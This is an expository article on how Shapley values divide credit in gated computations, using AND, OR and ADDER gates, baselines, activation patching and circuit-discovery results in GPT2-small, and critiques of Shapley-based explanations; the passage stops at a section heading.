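# Misleading Shapley credit in gated computations: AND-gates, multiplicative gates and attention

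## How Shapley values divide credit, and what a gate does

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the result. The idea is that those who contribute more to the groups they belong to should get more (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). Economists and political scientists have long applied the rule to markets and parliaments, and more recently it has become a common way to explain machine-learning models. The model's inputs are treated as the participants and its output as the proceeds, and each input gets a score for its share of the output. Researchers also use the rule to score training examples, data sources and a model's internal components (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *First-Order Efficiency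 for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*).

Many computations contain gates, which control whether, or how strongly, another part reaches the output. A gate and the part it controls often produce nothing without each other, so it is hard to say how much of the result to credit to each. The Shapley value still gives a definite split, but we can learn more or less from it about how the gate works depending on details of the definition.

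### Players, payoffs and baselines

A Shapley calculation divides credit among a set of players $N$, which are inputs or internal components. It uses a payoff function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the players in $S$ are present. So $v(N)$ is the full output and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with no players.

A model that expects ten numbers cannot run on seven, so we have to choose a baseline, the state that stands for a player's absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: zero, the average value in the data, a sample drawn from the data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. With a fixed baseline, $v(S)$ is the model's output when the players in $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. We can also draw the baseline from a distribution and average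 the outputs. Because Shapley values are linear, each player's score is then the average of its scores for the individual baselines, a fact that *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses to compute the scores.

Another option is to let $v(S)$ be the average output over the cases in the data that share the actual values of the players in $S$. With this conditional payoff function, correlations between the inputs affect the scores, sometimes with odd results. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, take a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In their data $x$ is nearly always 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. The output for that case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing that $x = 5$ identifies the rare case, so $x$ raises the payoff from 2.5 to 25 if it joins before $y$. Each input scores 11.25, although the model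 never uses $x$. With a fixed baseline, $x$ would score zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that the conditional payoff function and the one that averages over a distribution of baselines agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, so a score means little unless the reader knows which payoff function was used.

### The formula, and a case where the scores match the mechanism

When a player joins a set of players who are already present, the payoff changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the players can join. For $n$ players,

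$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before player $i$. With two players, joining first and joining second each have a weight of one half. With three, joining first and joining last each have a weight of one third, and joining second has a weight of one sixth for each of the two players who could have joined first.

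The leave-one-out effect, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, is how much the output falls when player $i$ is removed from the full set. It is the player's marginal contribution when joining last, so it enters the Shapley average with weight $1/n$. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for other scores because it depends only on a model's outputs, not on how the arithmetic inside is arranged.

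For example, a taxi charges 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre and 0.50 euros per minute. The trip to explain covered 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, and the baseline trip covered 4 kilometres in 10 minutes. The players are distance and time.

| Players at their actual values | Fare in euros |
|---|---|
| neither | 16 |
| distance | 28 |
| time | 21 |
| both | 33 |

Distance adds 12 euros whether it joins first (28 − 16) or second (33 − 21). Time adds 5 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore 12 and 5, which sum to 17, the difference between the two fares. The fixed charge gets no share because both trips include it.

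Here the scores match the mechanism, meaning the way the parts combine, including what would happen if someone changed one of them. Shortening the trip to 4 kilometres would take 12 euros off the bill however long the trip lasted, and dividing 12 euros by the six extra kilometres gives the rate of 2 euros per kilometre. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that, in general, each input's score in a linear model with independent inputs is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. This works because a player's marginal contribution is the same whichever other players are present, so averaging over orders loses no information. A gate breaks that condition because what the signal adds depends on whether the gate is already present.

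### The four axioms

The case for averaging in this particular way rests on four axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores sum exactly to the full payoff minus the baseline payoff, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Writers on machine learning often call this completeness.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every set $S$ that contains neither player, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Null player, or dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
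- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the scores, $\phi_i(av + bw) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.

Together, these axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely. Shapley's own list, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value*, had three axioms because his version of efficiency already covered players who add nothing. The usual proof writes a payoff function as a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which a particular group earns one unit only if all its members are present. The first three axioms determine the scores in each simple game, and by linearity the scores in the full game are the weighted sum of these. Serrano finds the theorem surprising because none of the axioms, except possibly the null-player axiom, suggests marginal contributions.

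People find linearity the hardest axiom to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano calls it a mathematical convenience. Kumar and colleagues object that adding two games together has no obvious meaning, and that the axiom suits models that are themselves sums. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it by arguing that any set of additive scores is a forced linearisation of the model, which should at least preserve the model's existing linear structure. For gates, though, the division of credit depends mostly on efficiency and symmetry.

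Efficiency requires Shapley values to add up to the full output. They include no separate score for joint effects, so if two players produce something together that neither produces alone, the whole amount must go to one player or be split between them. Leave-one-out effects don't have this constraint and can add up to far more than the output.

Symmetry depends only on payoffs. Serrano gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which passing a law takes 51 votes. Two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one seat each. Any two of the three larger parties can pass a law, and the single-seat parties never turn a losing side into a winning one. The Shapley value therefore gives a third of the power to each of the three larger parties, including the one with 5 seats, and nothing to the rest. This is a sensible measure of who can swing a vote, but not of party size, since seats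 affect the payoff function only through who wins. In the same way, two parts of a computation get equal scores whenever their effects on the payoff are interchangeable, even if they do different jobs. With only two players, this requires only that $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\})$.

### Gates and signals

A gate controls whether a signal gets through, much as a microphone's mute switch controls whether a speaker's voice reaches the room. The terms "gate" and "signal" come from work on neural networks. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) uses them for long short-term memory networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep information in memory cells. Engineers designed the gates in these networks to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves.

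The mute switch is a logical AND because sound comes out only if the switch is on and somebody is speaking. If a volume slider replaces the switch, the gate becomes a multiplication, $g \times s$, where $g$ is the slider setting and $s$ is the voice level. A slider at 0.5 and a voice at level 8 give an output of 4. The gates in Arras and colleagues' networks are also multiplicative. A function keeps the gate between 0 and 1, while the signal can be positive or negative. Since $0.5 \times 8$ equals $8 \times 0.5$, the product alone doesn't show which factor is the gate. A factor is the gate because of how somebody designed it or how the network has come to use it.

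Attention is the central operation in transformer language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model computes a positive weight for every token it can draw on, and these weights sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which are lists of numbers holding the information each token can pass on. Each weight is a gate, and the value vector it multiplies is the signal. The gates depend on each other, since more weight on one token means less on the others.

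### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation, another family of methods, starts with a neural network's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, splitting each unit's relevance among the units that feed it in proportion to what they contributed. Arras and colleagues compare this to the conservation of electric charge. Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the input scores sum to the output, apart from whatever constant terms and numerical stabilisers absorb. This resembles the efficiency property of Shapley values, but the rules are local, and the result is not in general a Shapley value. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also distinguishes tracing relevance through a network's interior from measuring what inputs contribute relative to a baseline. Products need a separate rule. The equal-split rule gives each factor half, and *RelP* (2025) applies it to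 multiplicative gates when tracing which components of a language model carry out a task. The signal-take-all rule gives the signal everything. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) justifies this on the grounds that the gate has already affected the output by setting how much of the signal gets through. Because the rules are local, the bracketing of a product can matter. In an example from You and colleagues, a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Halving at each step gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 8 each in both cases, and the leave-one-out effects are 24 each. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the problem comes from working locally, since Shapley's own rule, applied one multiplication at a time, also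 gives unequal scores that change with the bracketing.

### When a score misleads

A score misleads about mechanism when two computations get the same scores but respond differently to intervention, and a reader would naturally infer the wrong one. Intervention means changing an input or a component and rerunning the computation. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the effect of an intervention from attribution, which decomposes a single prediction, and consider confusing the two a major source of misreading.

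A Shapley value can mislead even when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, and because $x is the only player, efficiency gives it a score of 2. The straight line $f(x) = 2x$ has the same average output, and the same output and score at $x = 1$. But raising $x$ to 2 raises the line's output to 4 and lowers the curve's to 1. Someone who sees a positive score and knows that $x$ is already above average may well conclude that raising it further would increase the output, which is wrong for the curve.

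*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any method that satisfies efficiency and a form of linearity, uncountably many pairs of models have the same scores at an input but behave arbitrarily differently near it. Conversely, models with different scores can behave identically there. The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend between the input and the baseline, as neural networks are. It is a worst-case result and does not show how common such pairs are among trained models, though the paper also reports failures on average, for polynomial models and on eight standard datasets.

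The test's condition about the reader matters as much as its condition about the models. Any short list of numbers is compatible with many functions, so if shared scores were enough to make a method misleading, every summary of a model would be misleading. In Kumar and colleagues' example, the score of 2 correctly measures how far the person's output is above the average, so a reader who wanted to know only that would get the right answer whether the model was the curve or the line.

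## An open AND-gate: equal shares for inputs that are each necessary

Suppose a bank vault opens only if the manager and the cashier both turn their keys. The vault is an AND-gate with two inputs, and it is open, with an output of 1, when both inputs are 1. Relative to a baseline where neither key is turned, the Shapley value gives the manager and the cashier one half each. But turning either key back would close the vault, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1.

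The equal split follows directly from the axioms. The simple games used to prove Shapley's theorem are called unanimity games, and the one for a group $T$ has the payoff function

$$u_T(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \subseteq S, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The vault is a unanimity game, in which the payoff is 1 if every member of a group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Here $T$ has two members. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, proves the result for a group of $n$ members. A player outside $T$ never changes the payoff and so gets zero. By efficiency, the members of $T$ must share exactly 1. If either of two members of $T$ joins a set that contains neither, the other is still missing, so the payoff is 0 in both cases. The two are therefore symmetric and must get equal scores. Since this holds for every pair, each member of $T$ gets $1/n$.

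Averaging over orders gives the same answer. The payoff jumps from 0 to 1 when the last member of $T$ arrives, and each member arrives last in $1/n$ of the orders.

Each input's share shrinks as the number of inputs grows, although every input remains necessary. If a lender's program approves only applications that meet ten conditions, each condition gets a Shapley value of 0.1 for an approved applicant, measured against a baseline in which none holds. Failing any one condition would still have led to rejection, so a low Shapley value does not mean that the output would be the same without that input.

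In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) describe unanimity games as models of pure interaction, because the members of $T$ produce something only together. In an AND-gate, the interaction term is the whole output. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect such interactions in language, for example between "not" and "good" in a model that classifies reviews as favourable or not.

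### From unanimity games to every game

Most computations are not pure AND-gates, but every payoff function is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The economist John Harsanyi called the weights dividends in 1959. To find them, first subtract the baseline payoff so that $v(\varnothing) = 0$. Each single player's dividend is what it earns alone. A pair's dividend is whatever the two earn together beyond their separate earnings, and larger groups follow the same pattern:

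$$d_{\{i\}} = v(\{i\}), \qquad d_{\{i,j\}} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}), \qquad d_T = v(T) - \sum_{S \subsetneq T} d_S.$$

By construction, the payoff of any set is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it, so $v = \sum_T d_T\, u_T$. The weights $d_T$ are unique. If two different choices of weights gave the same $v$, their difference would be a set of weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of unanimity games was zero everywhere. Narahari rules this out by taking a smallest group with a nonzero weight in that sum. Every smaller group inside it has weight zero, so the sum evaluated at that group equals the group's own weight. That weight must then be zero, which is a contradiction.

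Linearity now carries the equal split over to the whole game:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d_T}{|T|}.$$

*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) recounts Harsanyi's result that dividing each group's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley value. The Shapley value therefore splits every interaction term equally, as it did with the vault, whether or not the function is an AND-gate. In the taxi example, the dividends are 12 euros for distance, 5 for time and 0 for the pair, so the scores matched the mechanism because there was no interaction to divide.

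Splitting each group's dividend equally among its members doesn't always give people equal totals. In one of Narahari's examples, three people can earn 300 dollars if the first works with at least one of the other two, and nothing otherwise. The first and second have a dividend of 300, and so do the first and third. The group of three has a dividend of −300, because all three together earn only 300 and the pairs' dividends already add up to 600. The first person therefore gets 150 + 150 − 100 = 200 dollars, and the others get 150 − 100 = 50 each.

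These scores reflect that the first person is indispensable and the other two are interchangeable. But three people who worked separately and earned 200, 50 and 50 dollars would get the same scores. If the second person left that group, the total would fall by 50 dollars, whereas in Narahari's game it would not fall.

### AND, OR and ADDER

Two inputs are enough to show how much the scores can leave out. In the three gates compared here, both inputs are 1 and each has a baseline of 0. AND outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and ADDER outputs the average of the two. An AND-gate with one input at 0 raises a separate problem. The table gives each gate's output for different sets of players, then the effects of a single player, which are the same for both players.

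| | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one player | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Output with both players | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of adding a player to the baseline | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing a player from the full set | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of each player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dividend of the pair | 1 | −1 | 0 |

With two players there are only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of two effects:

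$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding the player to the baseline, and the second is the effect of removing it from the full set. These are 0 and 1 for AND, 1 and 0 for OR, and 1/2 and 1/2 for ADDER. The difference between the two effects distinguishes the gates, but their average is 1/2 for all three, so the Shapley value is the same for each gate.

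Each player also gets 1/2 in any other gate where either player alone produces the same amount $c$. Adding a player to the baseline has an effect of $c$ and removing it from the full set has an effect of $1 - c$, so the average is 1/2 whatever $c$ is. AND, OR and ADDER are the cases where $c$ is 0, 1 and 1/2, but $c$ could also be 5 or −3. We therefore learn nothing more from the scores once we know that the two players are interchangeable and that the output rises from 0 to 1.

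Larger gates also give equal shares. Suppose $n$ inputs are all at 1 and the output is 1 whenever at least $k$ of them are present. In every order, the $k$-th input to join raises the output from 0 to 1. Each input is equally likely to be in that position, so each gets a Shapley value of $1/n$, whatever the value of $k$. The gate is AND when $k = n$ and OR when $k = 1$. Serrano's parliament, in which any two of the three larger parties can pass a law, has $n = 3$ and $k = 2$.

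Anyone who wants to change the output needs to know whether the gate is an AND-gate or an OR-gate. If the vault needs both keys, removing one secures it, but if either key opens it, securing it requires removing both. Whether the equal scores mislead also depends on which gate readers would infer from them, which experiments with people would have to test.

The missing information is easy to supply with two players, because computing the Shapley value already involves computing both effects for each player. One can report those effects separately, or report the pair's dividend as interaction indices do. With more players there are many more sets to consider, so two effects per player no longer describe the whole payoff function, though they still distinguish AND from OR.

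### Noising and denoising

Researchers looking for circuits in language models often measure these two effects separately. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. The components are usually attention heads, each of which performs its own attention operation, and MLPs, which process each position in the text by itself.

Researchers use activation patching to find out which components of a model matter. They run the model on one prompt, save a component's output, and insert it in place of that component's output while the model runs on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". The two prompts differ almost only in the landmark, so patching identifies the parts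 of the model that process landmarks and their locations, but not the parts that only detect that the text is English.

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in". Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If "Rome" is then no longer the top prediction, the component was necessary for the answer. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and the component was sufficient to restore the answer if "Rome" becomes the top prediction again. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

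In Shapley terms, the corrupted activation is the baseline. Noising one component removes a player from the full set, and denoising one adds a player to the baseline, so the results of both tests follow from the table above. Noising reveals both inputs of an AND-gate, because corrupting either one breaks the output. Denoising reveals neither, because restoring one input leaves the other corrupted. For an OR-gate, denoising reveals both inputs and noising reveals neither. For an ADDER, both tests reveal both inputs.

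Components in a real circuit feed into each other, which makes noising and denoising results harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by promoting "Prize". Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The head's output and "Peace" form an AND-gate, so restoring one isn't enough while the other is still corrupted. But the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of everything before it, so restoring it is enough, and a component can therefore pass the denoising test just because it comes last in the circuit.

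Gates in real models also only approximate logical ones. Some models contain backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these as OR-gates, but the replacement is usually incomplete. They cite a finding that the backup makes up for about 70% of the loss, so if a head normally contributes an amount $X$, noising it causes a fall of only $0.3X$.

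We treat the head and its backup as two players and assume that the backup adds nothing while the main head works. The main head adds $X$ if it joins first and $0.3X$ if it joins second, so its Shapley value is $0.65X$. The backup gets $0.35X$, all from the ordering in which it joins first, even though it contributes nothing in the run being explained. Its score is a reasonable measure of its potential contribution but quite misleading as a description of that run.

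### The three gates in GPT2-small

Existing methods for finding circuits mostly rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR-gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* by using the difference between noising and denoising to sort a model's connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Their ADDER is a plain sum, but the logic is the same.

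Methods differ in how many of an OR-gate's connections they miss. ACDC works backwards from the output and tests each connection in turn, permanently removing it if the output hardly changes without it. With an OR-gate, it removes the first connection it tries. The second is then essential and stays, so the result depends on the order of the search. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others remain in place, so it misses both. EdgePruning trains a mask that keeps as few connections as it can without changing the output. It keeps one of the two, and the mask's starting values determine which. Chen and colleagues confirmed these results in a tiny artificial transformer with known gates. When they switched to denoising, the same failures appeared for AND-gates instead.

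They then ran the three methods on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019, on three tasks. In the first, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the second, it should complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" so that the second year is later than the first. In the third, it should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves". The corrupted prompts change a name in the first task, the year in the second, and "girls" to "girl" in the third.

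For each task, the researchers found one circuit by noising and another of equal size by denoising. They classified connections in only the noising circuit as AND, those in only the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

To check these labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, repeating this 30 times per component on the task with names. For AND-gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR-gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Removing one connection to an AND-gate was bound to do some damage, since a connection gets the AND label partly because removing it alone matters. The small additional damage from removing a second is more informative.

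The labels also fit what the components do. Chen and colleagues compared their gates with earlier research that had worked out the roles of many heads in the task with names. AND-gates mostly combined connections from heads with different roles. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that look at the previous word. OR-gates almost always combined connections from heads with the same role, which suggests that these heads were backups for each other. So, at least in this circuit, equal Shapley values hide the difference between parts that do different jobs and parts that can replace each other.

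Noising and denoising together also produced more complete circuits, missing fewer important connections. (This "completeness" is unrelated to the efficiency axiom, which sometimes has the same name.) Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing one found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP.

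The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. With 1,000 connections on the task with names, the noising circuits disagreed on about 22 more connections than the combined circuits under ACDC, about 90 more under EdgePruning, and only about 5 more under EAP. The small difference for EAP is expected, because it misses OR-gates consistently instead of picking one of their inputs at random.

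To build the combined circuits with ACDC and EAP, Chen and colleagues added each connection's noising effect to its denoising effect. For an ideal two-input gate, this sum is twice the Shapley value. It is 1 for each input of an AND, OR or ADDER gate, so it picks up inputs that one of the tests would miss. But the sum can't identify the type of gate, so the researchers had to use the separate noising and denoising results to label the gates.

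The evidence is limited to one small model and three short, artificial tasks. The labels also depend on the noising and denoising circuits having the same number of connections. If one is much larger, ADDER connections get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues chose equal sizes because their own measure of mislabelling was acceptable there. Their theory also assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. When the circuits ran on their own, the combined versions reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising versions, except with EAP. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

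### Using the gates to change a model

The type of gate could matter in practice for unlearning, which removes a model's knowledge of some subject while keeping its other abilities. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for what the model should forget and another for what it should retain, and translates both into logical formulas. Changing one input is enough to disable an AND-gate, whereas an OR-gate is disabled only when all its inputs are changed. A solver looks for an assignment that switches off the forget circuit and leaves the retain circuit on. *CLUE* then fine-tunes the components that the solver marks for forgetting, and treats those with conflicting requirements separately.

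The formulas cannot express sums, so an ADDER becomes an OR in the forget circuit and an AND in the retain circuit. Both choices are cautious, because removing everything an ADDER contributes requires changing all its inputs, and keeping everything requires preserving them all. In tests on 7-billion-parameter models, where the material to forget was hazardous biology, cyberattacks and harmful responses, the method removed more and preserved more than earlier ways of choosing what to edit, while changing fewer parameters.

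*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, suggests that knowing the gates may help less than this implies. The researchers tracked circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and found that the important components changed during training, even for tasks the models already performed well. On arithmetic, training only 800 components from the circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones with the same proportions of attention and MLP components. When the researchers had a model unlearn hazardous biology, using the circuit worked slightly better than random selection, with a forgetting score of 0.736 against 0.716. They attribute this difference to factual knowledge sitting mostly in MLPs and moving less during training. An intervention that correctly identifies a gate in the current model can therefore be a poor guide to the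 model after an update.

### The equal share as a fair division

One half may still be the right share for an input to an AND-gate. According to *Introduction to the Shapley Value* (Roth, 2005), Shapley set out to put a number on the value of playing a game. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. Someone who might become one of the vault's two keyholders, and doesn't know whether the other will already be there, can expect to add one half. If there is a reward of 1 for opening the vault, any claim one keyholder could make to more than half, the other could make too, and paying both their leave-one-out effects would cost 2, twice the reward.

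Some researchers who apply the Shapley value to machine learning also claim no more than this. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider attributions useful, for example to check whether a model relies on words associated with race or gender, but note that attributions "don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance". Equal scores for the two inputs of an AND-gate are consistent with that description. It would be a mistake to read them as evidence about which gate the model contains.

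The case that equal shares are fair assumes that the payoff function contains everything that matters for the division. Dehez points out that in 1953 Shapley considered giving symmetric players different weights to reflect differences that the game leaves out. With such weights, a gate and its signal could split their joint dividend 20 to 80, and the scores would still sum to the output. Besner, a mathematician at HFT Stuttgart, notes that Harsanyi's argument for equal division assumes that each group guarantees its members a dividend on top of whatever they receive from other groups. The payoffs of an AND-gate can't settle whether the cashier deserves more than the manager, or the signal more than the gate, so any reason for an unequal split has to come from elsewhere.

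Even within a circuit, the equal share is right for some decisions and misleading for others. In GPT2-small, Chen and colleagues also divide a gate's effect equally among its connections, so an AND-gate with two connections and an effect of 0.8 gives each of them 0.4. They suggest that this is why EdgePruning keeps relatively few AND connections. The 0.4 is misleading if you are deciding whether to cut just one of the two connections, because you would lose the full 0.8. But if you can keep only a limited number of connections and are deciding whether to include the whole gate, 0.4 is the correct effect per connection. An OR-gate with the same effect also gives each connection 0.4, which is wrong for both decisions. Cutting one connection loses none of the effect, and keeping only one preserves the full 0.8, so the effect per connection kept is 0.8.

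## A closed AND-gate: credit for an input that changes nothing

Suppose the cashier has turned one key of the vault but the manager has not turned the other. The vault is shut, and it would stay shut if the cashier turned the key back. With one common choice of baseline, the cashier's key still gets a positive Shapley value, although most people would say it has nothing to do with the result.

Let $x_1$ be the manager's key and $x_2$ the cashier's, so the input is (0, 1) and the output is 0. We treat an absent key as equally likely to be turned or not, and let the payoff be the average output:

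$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac14, \qquad v(\{1\}) = 0, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac12, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 0.$$

If we know nothing about either key, one of the four combinations opens the vault. If we know only that the cashier has turned a key, one of two does. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(0 - \tfrac14\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(0 - \tfrac12\bigr) = -\tfrac38, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\bigr) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = \tfrac18.$$

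The scores sum to −1/4, the output minus the baseline average. The cashier's key gets its 1/8 entirely from the order in which it comes first. Its leave-one-out effect is zero.

The score for a distribution of baselines is the average of the scores for each baseline, which is where the 1/8 comes from.

| Fixed baseline ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Manager's key | Cashier's key |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
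| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Average of the four | −3/8 | 1/8 |

Only the baseline (1, 0) gives the cashier's key any credit. In that baseline the manager's key is already turned, so the cashier's key opens the vault if it joins first. The vault shuts again when the manager's key joins and is turned back. The axioms are the same in every row, so the credit also depends on the baseline.

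With a baseline of (0, 0), the vault is shut in both the baseline and the actual case, so there is no difference to divide and both keys get zero credit. The manager's key gets zero even though the vault is shut because the manager hasn't turned it. The baseline (1, 1) comes closest to that ordinary explanation.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a logical definition of relevance to argue that an input like the cashier's key should always score zero. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set, and otherwise irrelevant.

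At (0, 1), the manager's unturned key guarantees that the vault stays shut. The two keys together also guarantee this, but they are not a minimal sufficient set, so the cashier's key is irrelevant. At (0, 0), each unturned key is sufficient by itself, so both are relevant, even though turning only one would leave the vault shut.

We can also find the relevant features by asking which ones would have to change to alter the output. At (0, 1), the smallest change that opens the vault involves only the manager's key, and at (0, 0) it involves both keys. In general, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, illustrate this with a decision tree with four features. Three of them form the only minimal sufficient set, and changing any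 one of these three, but not the fourth, changes the output.

Huang and Marques-Silva expect any sensible measure of importance to be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. They show that Shapley values with the uniform average as payoff can violate both expectations, and can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

### A selector switch

One of their functions is a selector, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3)$, which outputs $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. The table gives the average output for each set of players in two cases. In both, $x_1 = 1$, so the output is $x_2$ and $x_3$ has no effect on it.

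| Players present | Input (1, 0, 1) | Input (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_3$ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

At (1, 0, 1), the selected microphone is silent. The switch and that microphone form the only minimal sufficient set, so the other microphone, $x_3$, is irrelevant. But $x_3$ raises the payoff by 1/4 both when it joins first and when it joins after $x_2$ alone. These contributions have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so its Shapley value is 1/8, the same as the cashier's key.

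At (1, 1, 1), both microphones are live. The minimal sufficient sets are {switch, $x_2$} and {$x_2$, $x_3$}, so all three inputs are relevant. The switch's Shapley value is still zero, because the 1/4 it adds when it joins after $x_2$ alone cancels the 1/4 it subtracts when it joins after $x_3$ alone.

In a four-input example from Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, an irrelevant input gets the largest score. The input $x_4$ gates a signal that is 1 when exactly two of the other three inputs are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the gate is open but the signal is 0. Changing any one of the first three inputs would change the output, but closing the gate would not. Yet the gate scores about 0.17 and the others about −0.12 each. The gate gets credit because Shapley values also count cases where some of the first three inputs are unknown. In those cases the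 signal may be 1, so opening the gate raises the average output.

These failures also occur outside Boolean functions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) extended the examples to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give a model with two binary features and a numerical output. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. At (1, 1), $x_1$ alone fixes the output, but it scores zero and $x_2$ scores 1/4. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) still gives $x_2$ the higher score, 1 compared with 1/2 for $x_1$. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a continuous model with the same pattern, so the failure doesn't depend on the sudden jumps of discrete functions.

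### Why the failures occur at any size

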